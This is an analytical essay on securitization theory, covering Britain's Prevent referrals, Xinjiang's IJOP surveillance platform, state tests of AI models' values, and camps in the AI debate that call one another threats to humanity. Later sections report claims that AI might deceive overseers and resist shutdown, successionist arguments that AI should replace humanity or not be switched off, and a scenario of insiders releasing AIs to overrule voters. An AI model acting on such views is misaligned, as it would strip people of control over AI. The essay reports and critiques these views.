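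Officials in Xinjiang did not all accept the need for the camps. Wang Yongzhi, who ran the county of Yarkand, quietly released more than 7,000 detainees, according to the leaked files. The party removed and prosecuted him, and circulated his confession as a warning to other officials. Their later obedience is therefore weak evidence that they believed the claim of an existential threat. Foreign governments were also divided. In October 2022 the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17, with 11 abstentions, against debating the UN assessment.

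### Was politics normal before the emergency?

Securitization theory focuses on the moment when a speaker moves an issue out of normal politics. Howell and Richter-Montpetit (2019), in *Is securitization theory racist?*, objected to this starting point. They wrote that the Copenhagen School imagines normal politics as reasoned, civilized dialogue, modeled on Europe, and treats securitization as a slide back towards a "primal anarchy" that it locates especially in Africa. On their reading, the theory therefore overlooks colonial conquest and the racial violence that liberal states routinely commit. They called its foundations racist and asked whether even the word "securitization" was worth keeping.

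Wæver and Buzan (2020), in *Racism, Reading and Responsibility*, replied at length and angrily. Their main answer was that "normal politics" in the theory means whatever passed as normal in a given society before someone invoked a threat, and the 1998 book states that undemocratic societies have rules too. They also argued that their work presents Europe's past as exceptionally violent, since European leaders justified integration partly as a defence against that past. Finally, they accused their critics of misquoting them. Two of the longest quotations in the article came from a passage that set out an opponent's view, and a third was by the philosopher Marina Sbisà, not Wæver.

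Other academics soon joined the dispute. In *It isn’t just about Wæver and Buzan* (Duck of Minerva, 2020), one scholar called the critics' reading "tendentious" but thought their wider agenda worthwhile. The International Relations department at the University of Sussex objected to personal attacks on the two critics and to pressure on journals to retract articles about race.

Wæver and Buzan are more convincing on the meaning of "normal politics", because the 1998 passage they cite supports their claim. The definition also works well for Xinjiang, where the detentions of 2017 were a drastic change from the year before. But it doesn't fully answer the complaint about routine violence. If normal means whatever came before, a government that has mistreated a minority for generations can continue without any securitizing move, and the theory doesn't cover that mistreatment. Wæver and Buzan could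 reply that their theory is only about what changes when someone declares a threat. That is reasonable, as long as nobody takes the absence of a declaration as a sign that a group is safe.

Kihato (2025), in *Securitization is (normal) politics*, found that security claims about migrants in Kenya are hard to separate from everyday politics. Politicians there use such claims to pursue ordinary ambitions. The Copenhagen School recommends a return to normal politics, but in a country like Kenya that might bring migrants little relief.

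## Can a group be shut out without a declared emergency?

The Kenyan politicians Kihato studied made their claims about migrants in public, but an eligibility test like the one that could deny the Fallow movement its share can exclude a group without any such claim. Scholars of the Paris School study this kind of exclusion, and they locate security more in the routine work of officials and technologies than in declared emergencies.

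### Security as office work

The French political scientist Didier Bigo set out the approach in a 2002 article on immigration. Europeans had come to see migrants as a security problem. Bigo attributed this largely to police officers, border guards, intelligence officers and others whose job is to manage risk and fear, and he rejected rising crime and terrorism as the explanation. These professionals gain authority by fighting terrorists, spies and counterfeiters, then use it against other people, such as political activists, travellers and citizens whose parents were born abroad.

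*‘Securitization’ revisited* explains the mechanism using the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's concept of a field, a social space whose members compete for standing and come to share habits and assumptions. When agencies that deal with terrorism, drugs, asylum and migration work together, they start to treat all four as parts of one "security continuum". The European Union's Eurodac database, for example, began in 2003 as a store of asylum seekers' fingerprints, which officials used to work out which country should handle a claim. Since 2015, an ordinary EU regulation has also let police search it when they investigate terrorism and other serious crimes.

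In *What's in an act?* (2011), Jef Huysmans argued that dramatic speeches about security were giving way to practices and devices that look banal, which he called "little security nothings". Enough small changes, such as a new box on a form or a link between two databases, can leave a group under constant suspicion, even if each seems too minor to debate in parliament. Bigo has since written that systematic suspicion of whole categories of people leads to "lists of persons of interest", and that the categories keep growing.

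The mechanism is easier to document than Bigo's claim about its importance. Bombings frighten people whether or not officials encourage the fear, and some smugglers do work with terrorists. *‘Securitization’ revisited* accepts that such links can be real but argues that treating migration only as a security matter obscures other ways of understanding it, for instance as a result of global inequality.

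### The dispute with the Copenhagen School

The Paris School holds that officials often don't need the speech or the broken rule that the Copenhagen School looks for. *‘Securitization’ revisited* cites the political scientist Tugba Basaran, who found that governments use the most ordinary laws to create seemingly exceptional places, such as the airport waiting zones where they hold some travellers.

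Wæver has resisted this shift towards routine. According to Vuori's *Securitization as a context-changing speech act* (2025), Wæver fears that scholars who study security purely as practice will end up mapping every interaction between people and will replace responsibility with causality. When a minister declares a group dangerous, the public knows whom to blame, but if the group's exclusion results from many small decisions, an analyst may be able to explain it without finding anyone who chose it.

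Many researchers now combine the two approaches, and Bigo himself came to describe insecurity as the product of both emergency speeches and competing bureaucracies. Speeches and bureaucratic routines can each influence the other. In a 2002 speech, Attorney General Ashcroft introduced a registration system that officials then ran routinely. But Huysmans has pointed out that technologies often come first and shape how politicians later describe a problem. A government that already has a database of foreigners may find it natural to look for terrorists there.

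The combined view fits most real cases better than either account alone, but it makes securitization harder to identify, because almost any form or password could count as a security practice. A useful test for exclusion is whether a routine takes something away from people, or subjects them to investigation, because they are classed as dangerous.

### From a definition to a referral

Prevent is the part of Britain's counter-terrorism strategy that tries to stop people from becoming terrorists or supporting terrorism. In 2011 the government extended it to non-violent extremism, which it defined as open opposition to "fundamental British values". Among these values it counted democracy, personal freedom, respect for the law and tolerance of other people's religions. The UK government's *Revised Prevent duty guidance* (2015) justifies the extension on the grounds that non-violent extremism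 can popularize views that terrorists exploit.

Opposing democracy is not a crime in Britain, so the government's values-based definition of extremism had little force by itself. The Counter-Terrorism and Security Act 2015 changed this by requiring schools, universities, health services, councils, prisons and the police to have "due regard to the need to prevent people from being drawn into terrorism". Under the guidance, their staff were to learn what the government meant by extremism, and councils were to deny extremists the use of public venues, consider filters on public computers, and write the duty into suitable contracts.

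The UK government's *Prevent duty guidance*, which replaced the 2015 version, calls the first steps "notice, check, share". Suppose a teacher notices that a pupil has begun to praise a terrorist group. The teacher checks the concern with the school's safeguarding lead and, if it remains, shares it with the police on a standard form. Specialist officers then decide whether the pupil may be susceptible to terrorism. If they think so, they pass the case to a Channel panel, which is chaired by the local council and includes health and education staff. The panel may adopt the case and offer support such as mentoring, but only if the pupil's parents consent.

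Under the guidance, it is far better for staff to refer someone who turns out to be harmless than to miss someone who needs help. Most referrals therefore go no further than the police. The figures below, from the Home Office's *Individuals referred to and supported through the Prevent Programme* (2025), cover England and Wales from April 2024 to March 2025.

| Stage | Number | Share of referrals |
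|---|---|---|
| Referred to Prevent | 8,778 | 100% |
| Discussed by a Channel panel | 1,727 | 20% |
| Adopted by the panel | 1,472 | 17% |
| Recorded as consenting to support | 767 | 9% |

The proportion is similar over the longer term. The Home Office's *Response to Lord Anderson's 'Lessons for Prevent' Report* (2026) counts more than 66,000 referrals since 2015 and just over 5,700 people who consented to support. Referrals have since risen to 10,293 in the year to September 2025, according to STV News' *Nearly 10,000 people referred to UK anti-terror programme in decade high*, and 36 per cent of these concerned children aged 11 to 15. ASIS International's *UK Extremism Intervention Program Saw Record Referrals in 2025* reports that 18 per cent of those referred that year were autistic.

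The police sent about half of all the people referred in 2024–25 to other services, such as health care, and some families refused support that a panel thought they needed, so the low share does not mean that nine referrals in ten were mistakes. The figures also don't show that Prevent works. By September 2025, 949 people from that year's adopted cases had left Channel with no remaining concerns, but that is more than the number who could have consented, even if everyone whose answer went unrecorded said yes. Some of them must therefore have left without receiving any Channel support.

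### What the screening misses

Prevent has also failed to stop people who went on to kill. Axel Rudakubana, who murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport in July 2024, had been referred to Prevent three times between 2019 and 2021. The police closed his case too early, partly because they could find no fixed ideology. A Channel panel had taken on Ali Harbi Ali years before he murdered the member of parliament David Amess in 2021, but his mentoring lapsed almost as soon as it began.

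After Southport, the government loosened the link between Prevent and ideology. Since February 2026 its published principles have stated that a referral doesn't require a clear ideology. Already in 2024–25, 56 per cent of referrals involved no identified ideology, but panels adopted only 7 per cent of those, compared with 34 per cent of referrals about the extreme right and 26 per cent of those about Islamist extremism.

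The government also adopted a new definition of extremism in March 2024, mainly to guide officials in deciding which groups to meet or fund. It covers ideologies based on violence, hatred or intolerance that aim to destroy other people's rights or overturn parliamentary democracy. One expert told a UK parliamentary committee that few extremists would recognize themselves in it, because white supremacists, for example, would say they want to keep races apart, not that they hate anyone. A group may therefore fail the test because of how an official describes its values. According to Beyond the Vote (2026), the government promised in a March 2026 plan to embed this definition and publish a yearly report on the state of extremism.

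Prevent excludes people only in a weak sense. A referral doesn't create a criminal record, and a pupil who refuses mentoring can stay in school. But if someone refuses, the police manage any remaining risk, according to the Home Office's *Prevent Programme Factsheet* (2026). Data can also stay on file after a case closes. In 2020 the High Court ruled that London's police had acted unlawfully by keeping data about a boy referred at the age of 11, although they had long since closed his case.

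### From an electricity bill to an investigation

Most Prevent cases have so far begun with a person noticing something. The Home Office is piloting ways to use online behaviour to identify people at risk, and wants clearer national rules for how schools respond to alerts from monitoring software. In Xinjiang, the police built a system that looks for suspicious behaviour automatically, on a far larger scale, and people had no right to refuse.

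The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) combines data about the region's residents and flags people for officials to investigate. For Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), researchers obtained the phone app that officials use with the platform, and Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse-engineered it. The researchers could see which behaviour the app singled out and which tasks it assigned, but they had no password and so could not see the records of particular people.

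The platform links each person's identity number to details such as height, car colour and phone, and it tracks phones, identity cards and vehicles. If a family starts using more electricity than the platform treats as normal, it marks this as a "micro-clue" and sends an official a task through the app. The official visits and asks for an explanation, but the app does not require anyone to tell the family why the official came. The official may also search the family's phones for any of 51 network tools that the app treats as suspicious, including WhatsApp. The official then files a report, which adds more data to the platform.

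Other triggers included using someone else's phone, often avoiding the front door, and being related to a person with a new phone number. A few concerned religion, such as preaching the Quran without permission, but most were not explicitly about religion or ethnicity. Human Rights Watch concluded that many, if not most, of the triggers had no clear connection to terrorism.

The authorities used these signals to list people for officials to assess for detention. In 2020 Human Rights Watch described a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture, whom the platform had apparently flagged before officials evaluated them. According to a police bulletin leaked to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists in 2019, the platform produced the names of 24,412 "suspicious" people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017, and the authorities sent 15,683 of them to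 the so-called training centres. That is 64 per cent of those flagged, whereas 9 per cent of Prevent referrals led to voluntary support.

Neutral criteria such as electricity use applied to everyone in Xinjiang, but the people in the camps were Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslims, because officials assessed the flagged names during a campaign against those groups' supposed extremism. The exclusion depended on political orders as well as routine. The platform turned Xi Jinping's orders into daily tasks and scored officials on how well they completed them, which presumably made it harder to drop a doubtful case.

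EFF, an American digital rights group, pointed out that officials had to enter enormous amounts of data into the platform by hand. More capable AI could do much of that work, including reading the messages on a family's phones.

### Testing a model's values

The Chinese government also applies tests to AI models. Its Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values". These are twelve official ideals, including democracy, harmony and patriotism, and the Communist Party largely decides what they mean. The measures also forbid content that incites subversion, separatism or extremism.

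A technical document of February 2024 turned these phrases into procedures. It lists 31 risks, eight of which it classes as violations of core socialist values. A developer must prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks and check a random sample of at least 1,000 answers, at least 90 per cent of which must be acceptable. The developer also needs two other sets of at least 500 questions each. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample from one set and at most 5 per cent of a sample from the other.

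The questions a model should not refuse cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a company can't pass by making its model avoid politics. The model has to give acceptable answers on these subjects. A national standard based on the document took effect in November 2025.

The government has announced the general rule, but much of its meaning depends on test questions and filters that companies write and rarely publish. A company that fears losing permission to operate may train its model to be stricter than the rule requires. The tests measure answers, so they do not show whether a Uyghur user gets worse help with an ordinary request than a Han user does.

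### The procurement form

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It directs federal agencies to buy only large language models built to be "truth-seeking" and to show "ideological neutrality", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025). The order presents diversity, equity and inclusion as its main example of an ideology that distorts facts. It cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, an apparent reference to Google's Gemini, which in 2024 produced pictures of black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era uniforms.

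In December 2025 the president's budget office (OMB) implemented the order through a memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). It gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to require compliance in their contracts and to let staff report outputs that break the principles. Vendors must supply documents such as summaries of training and evaluation scores, though CDO Magazine reports that agencies may not ask for a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Agencies must make compliance "material to eligibility and payment", according to GovWin IQ's *White House Expands Stance on Federal AI Regulation*. In May the Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026) added the requirements to the department's purchasing procedures.

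These rules are much looser than China's. They apply to what the government buys and set no pass mark, and Crowell & Moring note exceptions for national security systems and free open-source models. The order allows a model to express ideological judgments when a user asks for them, and the memo expires after two years unless the budget office extends it. A government may reasonably want its staff to get accurate answers, whichever party is in power.

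The wording is less neutral than the principle because it names one side's beliefs as the main example of dogma. A contracting officer judging a vendor's paperwork will probably look hardest for the bias that the order names. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, criticizes the memo as too lax because it lets vendors evaluate themselves and subjects existing contracts to weak scrutiny. If that is right, companies may change their documents more than their models. Unlike the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, the memo singles out no company, so a vendor that loses a sale may never know whether its model's values were the reason.

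### From a category to a share

Nobody has documented an AI developer or government using such a category to decide who gets a share of the future. The argument below is an inference from how these systems work.

AI companies' usage policies already forbid help for violent extremism, and automated filters enforce them. Suppose the Concord's companies have such a policy, and after the attack on the launch pad someone deletes the word "violent" to make the policy easier to apply. Russian legislators made a similar deletion in 2007. The filter now flags people who write that nobody should ever settle the stars. Another office, which checks whether movements are eligible for a share, needs a measure of risk and uses the filter's score. It rules that no movement may claim its share while the filter flags more than 0.5 per cent of its adherents.

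Suppose 300 of the Fallow movement's thirty million adherents are planning sabotage, and the filter catches 99 per cent of saboteurs and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of everyone else. It flags 297 saboteurs and about 300,000 harmless people. Only about one flagged person in a thousand is dangerous, but 1 per cent of the movement is flagged, which is twice the limit. The settlers stay under the limit because the filter was trained mostly on their writing and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of them. The Fallow movement loses its share even though no official has called it a threat.

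A procurement form could have a similar effect. If the Concord bought AI advisers only from vendors who certified their neutrality, and the form gave "anti-settlement dogma" as its example of bias, vendors would have a reason to train that view out of their models. The advisers might then treat an empty star system as wasted when they calculated what each movement needed.

This inference depends on conditions that may not hold. People blocked by one company's model can often use another, so a category matters most when a few systems control access to something essential. Developers may also notice that a filter treats one movement unfairly and fix it. And a score affects what people receive only if someone makes eligibility depend on it, and people could oppose that decision if they heard about it.

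### Hard to contest, easier to correct

The delegates who heard the chair's speech knew they were being asked to exclude the Fallow movement, so they had a chance to object. A filter doesn't give them that chance. The people it shuts out may not know it exists, and an AI system's refusal can look like a fault. Under Prevent, the police often can't tell a teacher what happened after a referral because they have to protect the pupil's confidentiality. Officials also have a legitimate reason to keep some criteria secret, since a terrorist who knew them could avoid meeting them.

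Responsibility is also hard to assign, as Wæver feared. In the Concord, one employee shortened a policy, another trained the filter, and a third reused its score. Each could defend their own decision as reasonable, and none of them decided to exclude thirty million people. A court reviewing any one of these decisions might find nothing wrong with it.

Errors in a routine are often easier to fix once found. A leader who has declared a group an existential threat loses face by withdrawing the claim, while an engineer can raise a threshold without accusing anyone of lying. Written categories and logged decisions also let outsiders calculate error rates. If the Concord published the filter's results for every movement, a statistician could see that it wrongly flagged Fallow adherents ten times as often as settlers.

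Britain's response to Southport included repairs of this kind. A senior police officer must now approve closing any case in which someone has been referred more than once. The unit that handles complaints about Prevent has moved to an independent commissioner's office, and the government has promised to decide by the end of 2026 whether there is a case for giving it statutory powers. But a murder gets far more attention than a family harmed by a mistaken referral, so the pressure after an attack is mostly to miss fewer dangerous people. The easiest way to do that is to flag more people, including more harmless ones.

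The authorities in Xinjiang had all the records they needed to count their mistakes. They had little reason to do so, because their instructions were to detain everyone who "ought to be taken", and no independent court or newspaper could force them to check.

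## How do the camps in the AI debate describe one another as threats to humanity?

People in the AI debate accuse each other openly, often by name, in books, lectures and parliamentary testimony, although routine practices can exclude people without any public accusation. Several camps claim to speak for humanity, and most of them describe another camp as a threat to it. No camp can currently deny anyone a share of the future, but some members work for, fund or advise the companies and governments that might later be able to.

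### Safety advocates

Safety advocates think that advanced AI could kill everyone or permanently take control from people. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic because he thought the company was "gambling with our lives" (Alexander, *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, 2026). *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that two well-known researchers, Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano, backed his warning. Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) lists several feared paths to disaster, including engineered diseases, systems that deceive their overseers and resist shutdown, and AI that improves itself faster than anyone can follow. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had put the chance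 of things going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes the starkest case that AI threatens humanity. They argue that developers grow AI systems through training and cannot choose what goals the systems end up with, and that a superintelligence with almost any strange goal would use up the resources people need to live. They want an international treaty that halts this work and puts advanced chips under supervision, with governments prepared, as a last resort, to destroy a data centre that breaks the rules. Bombing another country's data centre would normally be an act of war, so this is an extraordinary measure, and it would apply to all developers regardless of their beliefs.

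The AI researcher David Krueger made a similar proposal when he testified to Canada's parliament. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, he called computer chips a key point of intervention because the race would slow if nobody could get enough of them. He said that some people in the industry want money, some think a competitor will build the technology if they don't, and others want AI to replace humanity, which he called "an incredibly antisocial attitude". Krueger described certain people as a danger, but he proposed limiting hardware for everyone.

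In a January essay published by Imagining the Digital Future (2026), another safety advocate called extinction the "overriding priority," arguing that all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity dies out. This argument has the standard form of what the Copenhagen School calls a securitizing move, and the essay then proposes a way out, an international ban on more powerful AI.

### Accelerationists

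Accelerationists describe delaying AI as the danger. In his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023, the investor Marc Andreessen claimed that deaths which AI could have prevented, had nobody held it back, are "a form of murder" (quoted in Lovely, 2024, *Can Humanity Survive AI?*). He listed "existential risk", "sustainability" and "tech ethics" among the enemies of progress, though he added that his enemies were bad ideas, not bad people.

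Andreessen has a reasonable point about the harm of waiting. If AI would cure a disease five years sooner, a five-year pause would kill the patients who could not wait, and safety advocates have to weigh those deaths against the deaths a disaster would cause. Calling these deaths "murder" does not help with that comparison, because it treats a disagreement about probabilities as a crime. But Andreessen mostly wanted governments to leave developers alone, which a parliament can grant by ordinary vote, so his manifesto used emergency language without requesting an extraordinary measure.

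His allies include an online network called effective accelerationism, or e/acc. Lovely writes that it arose in reaction to calls to slow AI down, many of them from effective altruists, whose name it parodied. Its members call their opponents "decels". Another common insult is "doomer", which Qureshi, summarizing a podcast interview, describes as the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley. Both terms are mockery rather than accusations of endangering anyone.

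In autumn 2025, the investor Peter Thiel gave four private lectures in San Francisco about the Antichrist, the deceiver who in Christian tradition gains power before the end of the world. Newspapers obtained recordings. Thiel suggested that a modern Antichrist would rise by talking constantly about catastrophe and promising safety under a world government. He described this figure as "a luddite who wants to stop all science" and named Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as people of that type.

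Thiel's lectures contain an ordinary political argument. A treaty strong enough to stop AI everywhere would need a powerful enforcer, and nobody knows how people would remove it if it abused its power. Hobson and Corry worry similarly about surveillance of the whole planet. Thiel also accepted that some of the catastrophes were possible. But listeners who think Yudkowsky resembles the Antichrist have little reason to look for a safer treaty with him, as they might if they thought he had overlooked the dangers of world government. Thiel proposed no measure against the people he named.

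### Successionists

Successionists think it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from reward, told Lovely that human intelligence and consciousness "can go on without meat humans". In a *Wall Street Journal* article excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he compared AIs to children and asked whether parents would want a button to switch off a child who did something wrong. On one occasion he made his acceptance of human extinction conditional, saying it would be OK if humans really were holding the universe back from being as good as it could be.

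The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella organizes symposiums on a "worthy successor" to humanity. In a report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, he defines this as an intelligence so capable and wise that "you would gladly prefer that it (not humanity)" decide the future of life. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* reports that when former congressman Brad Carson told one of these gatherings he wanted AI to remain a tool, Faggella replied that it was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with Carson.

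Successionists seldom call their opponents an existential threat, and mostly ask them not to resist. But the accusation follows easily from their view, because if intelligence or consciousness matters in any body, permanent human control could waste most of the future. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly called efforts to protect human consciousness "speciesist". Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who opposes successionism, is quoted in Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* as saying that some people in AI regard a preference for humans as "a reprehensible mind virus". He thought that few people held this view, but that they had a lot of influence.

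Accelerationists and successionists only partly overlap. Guillaume Verdon, a founder of e/acc who posts as Beff Jezos, has argued that anyone who wants more intelligence in the universe should not stay "perpetually anchored to the human form". Andreessen, by contrast, promises that AI will improve the lives of people who already exist.

### Critics of all three

The philosopher Émile Torres regards these camps as branches of one movement. In Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, Torres treats successionism as an especially dangerous form of support for human extinction. In *AI Safety, Explained*, Torres (2026) extends the charge to safety advocates, calling the aims of their field, as traditionally conceived, "broadly pro-extinctionist".

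Torres argues that Nick Bostrom coined the term "existential risk" for anything that would prevent a cosmic utopia full of digital posthumans, and that Yudkowsky and others then founded AI safety to prevent existential catastrophes. So a "safe" superintelligence, in the field's original sense, is one that brings about this utopia, which might have no place for biological humans. Torres calls the underlying worldview TESCREAL, an acronym covering seven ideologies from transhumanism to longtermism. Torres considers the obvious alternative to be a ban on the dangerous technologies, as the computer scientist Bill Joy proposed in 2000.

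This is a fair criticism of some early writing, and it resembles Cremer and Kemp's complaint about Bostrom's definition. But the definition also covers extinction, and a person can work to prevent that without wanting posthumans. The label fits Yudkowsky's present demands badly, because he too wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Torres could answer that Yudkowsky would like to build it later, once someone knows how to do so safely, but the two would still vote the same way on a ban.

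Other critics care most about people whom AI already harms. The researchers Joy Buolamwini and Deborah Raji have studied discriminatory algorithms, and people in their field often say that talk of extinction distracts from such harms. Some commentators also accuse AI companies of spreading the fear to advertise their products or to obtain rules that shut out smaller competitors. Alexander replies that the leaders of these companies voiced the same fears before they had companies, and that academics share these fears. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, over half gave at least a 10 per cent chance to extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. The survey is good evidence that the fear is sincere and common, but not that it is correct or that companies will not profit from it.

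NPR's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) describes a debate among many perspectives with no single dividing line, so any table of camps simplifies it.

| | Referent object | Alleged threat | Measure demanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety advocates | Human survival and control | Uncontrolled AI and the race to build it | A treaty or ban, limits on chips |
| Accelerationists | Lives and growth that AI would bring | Delay, regulation, world government | Freedom for developers |
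| Successionists | Intelligence or consciousness in any body | Permanent human control | No resistance to AI successors |
| Torres | Humanity as it exists now | The worldview shared by the other three | No superintelligence |

### "Suicidal Compassion"

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the one-sentence 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. In September 2026, he shifted his warnings from AI systems to some of the people who build them. *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026) is the clearest case so far of a prominent figure in AI presenting a moral philosophy as a threat to human survival and suggesting that a government act against it.

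The argument has six steps:

1. Total utilitarianism says that the right action is the one that produces the most wellbeing, whoever experiences it.
2. AIs may one day get far more wellbeing than humans from the same resources.
3. Total utilitarianism would then favour giving the resources to AIs, even if humans died out.
4. Many influential people at AI companies are total utilitarians or lean that way.
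5. These people may have to choose between guaranteeing human survival and keeping open the chance of vast AI happiness, and some of them would risk extinction.
6. Their influence is therefore an "insider threat", and the government should not let it guide AI.

The first three steps are philosophical, and many utilitarians would accept them with qualifications. Hendrycks knows that Shulman and Bostrom proposed leaving humans a small share, but he thinks the proposal still shows that humans would lose if there had to be a choice.

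The fourth step is about particular people, and the evidence for it is thin. Hendrycks mentions a house that Amodei once shared with a leading effective altruist, two marriages, and a pattern of hiring through the movement. These facts show that the people know each other, but not that any of them accepts the third step. Hendrycks acknowledges that perhaps none of them would endorse extinction.

In the fifth step, Hendrycks imagines that the public votes to keep humans in charge of everything. Utilitarians at an AI company think the universe will lose too much happiness as a result, so they release AIs that can overrule the voters. He supports the scenario with quotations from two people, neither of whom proposed overruling an election. Both have worked at Forethought, a research organization, and not at an AI company. Matthew Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog (2026), did argue in *We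 Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* for giving AIs most high-stakes decisions, but Hendrycks leaves out the condition in the subtitle: "Once they're aligned, coherent, and well-tested." Hendrycks acknowledges that the other, Tom Davidson, was asking whether a takeover by one human might be worse than a takeover by AI.

The scenario is still worth guarding against. A few employees with access to a very powerful system could do enormous harm if they thought their own moral judgment outranked everyone else's, whether they were utilitarians, nationalists or religious zealots.

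The last step is a securitizing move in nearly every respect. Humanity is the referent object, utilitarian influence is the threat, and the public and government of the United States are the audience. In security work, "insider threat" usually means an employee who might steal secrets or sabotage equipment. Applying the term to a school of ethics puts a colleague with an unusual opinion in the same category as a spy. Hendrycks tentatively suggests that once machines can do most AI research, it "may make good sense" for the government to block utilitarian insiders' influence, but he does not explain how. The American administration has separately campaigned against effective altruism, so it could be receptive to the suggestion.

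### Where do the 5 and 10 per cent come from?

Hendrycks cites Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, to support his claim about the industry. Critch estimates that about 5 per cent of AI professionals accept human extinction because they think AI will be fitter for survival, and about 10 per cent because they think AI will be morally superior. Hendrycks treats the first group as accelerationists and the second as utilitarians, and concludes that utilitarians are the greater danger.

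In October 2024, Critch wrote in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* that more than 1 per cent of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10 per cent, seemed to feel okay about causing human extinction in the service of other goals. He based this estimate on conversations with hundreds of colleagues rather than a survey, and the people who talk to him about extinction may not be typical of AI developers.

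That post does not contain the separate figures of 5 and 10 per cent or the reasons attached to them, which presumably come from another statement by Critch. If nobody belonged to both groups, the figures would add up to 15 per cent, above the top of his 2024 range for all motives together. Critch also listed six attitudes that can lead to successionism, including selfishness, hatred of humanity, romantic attachment to an AI, and the feeling that AIs are our children, but he did not list utilitarianism.

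The estimates differ from the conclusion in two further ways. Someone who is not a utilitarian can think AI will be morally superior because it will be more honest or more just. The estimates also concern AI professionals in general, but Hendrycks cites the 10 per cent to support a claim about the industry's leaders. Still, if Critch is right about only 1 per cent of AI professionals, a large company could employ dozens of people who would not mind the end of humanity, and it would be sensible to make sure none of them could bring it about alone.

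Critch, who is more pessimistic than Hendrycks, gave humanity about a 15 per cent chance of surviving the development of AI. He expected people who tolerate human extinction to help cause it by letting machines take over one industry after another. He wanted laws that require human involvement in industry, social movements that celebrate humanity, and profitable businesses that serve people, such as the healthcare company he had founded. He did not propose removing the people who tolerate extinction from their jobs.

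### What can utilitarians reply?

Utilitarians commonly oppose human extinction for utilitarian reasons, and effective altruists have spent years and a great deal of money trying to prevent it. Nobody knows whether AIs can feel anything, and an AI that could feel might suffer. An AI that escaped human control would pursue whatever goals its training happened to produce, and those might not include anyone's happiness. So a utilitarian who wants a universe full of happy AIs should worry about losing control as much as anyone else, at least until someone works out how to control AIs' goals.

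That answers the charge for now, but it might not if researchers learn to build reliably happy AIs that could use the space and energy people live on. A strict total utilitarian would then have to argue that keeping humans alive takes few resources, or admit to preferring that AIs replace them. A few philosophers have defended replacement in print. Hendrycks is right that the theory can lead to this view and that most people would be appalled by it.

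Their horror doesn't refute the theory. Impartial concern for everyone's wellbeing would once have required slave owners to free their slaves, which most of them also found unacceptable. Philosophers do treat strong moral intuitions as evidence, and the intuition against ending humanity is among the strongest. But they also ask where an intuition comes from and whether a rival theory does better. Hendrycks offers Eigenism, which holds that people should care more about those they are more closely connected to. This naturally explains why parents put their own children first. But Hendrycks, who denies that the theory supports racism, also needs a convincing explanation of why a white man who feels more connected to other white men should not favour them.

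Hendrycks also argues that it would be undemocratic to let a worldview that most people reject guide a technology that affects everyone. This is a good reason to give the public a say over how AI behaves, but unpopularity is a poor test of whether a worldview is dangerous, because most people reject most value systems, including those of every small religion. Eigenism has far fewer adherents than utilitarianism, though he would reply that it matches what ordinary people already think.

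### Criticizing a view and excluding its holders

A philosopher who calls utilitarianism false is making an argument. A regulator who forbids companies to train AIs as strict utilitarians is regulating a product. That rule might greatly reduce the influence of utilitarian values, but utilitarians could still campaign against it. An official who removes utilitarians from their posts is excluding people for their beliefs. Hendrycks's phrase about blocking influence could mean either the regulator's rule or the official's exclusion, and the difference is important. He does write that he is not calling all utilitarians bad people, only misled.

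One can distinguish a rule about conduct from a rule about belief by asking whether it would stop a non-utilitarian who did the same thing and spare a utilitarian who obeyed. A ban on releasing powerful AI without authorization passes both tests. Screening employees for utilitarian opinions fails both, because it would miss a nationalist who planned an unauthorized release and exclude a utilitarian who would never have carried one out.

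Harsh language can accompany a narrow proposal. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, told Lovely that what Page and Sutton want "should be criminalized". Asked what he meant, he said he would outlaw efforts to build AI systems that could overpower people and are designed to have self-interest. Sutton could still lecture about succession under such a ban, but he could not build those systems.

People have also lost jobs over these views without government action. Michael Druggan posted successionist opinions online while working at Elon Musk's xAI. He then announced that he no longer worked there because of posts about his "stance on AI philosophy". An employer may have good reasons not to give someone with such views access to its most powerful systems. But if every company building advanced AI applied the same unwritten rule, people who held a disfavoured view would have no part in shaping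 the technology, without anyone having had to defend their exclusion.

### How fear can wreck a bargain

Each camp hears what the others say about it. A utilitarian who reads that the government should block people like her may conclude that her opponents will never let her values have any influence. She then has a reason to keep decisions away from them while she can, as Hendrycks fears she will.

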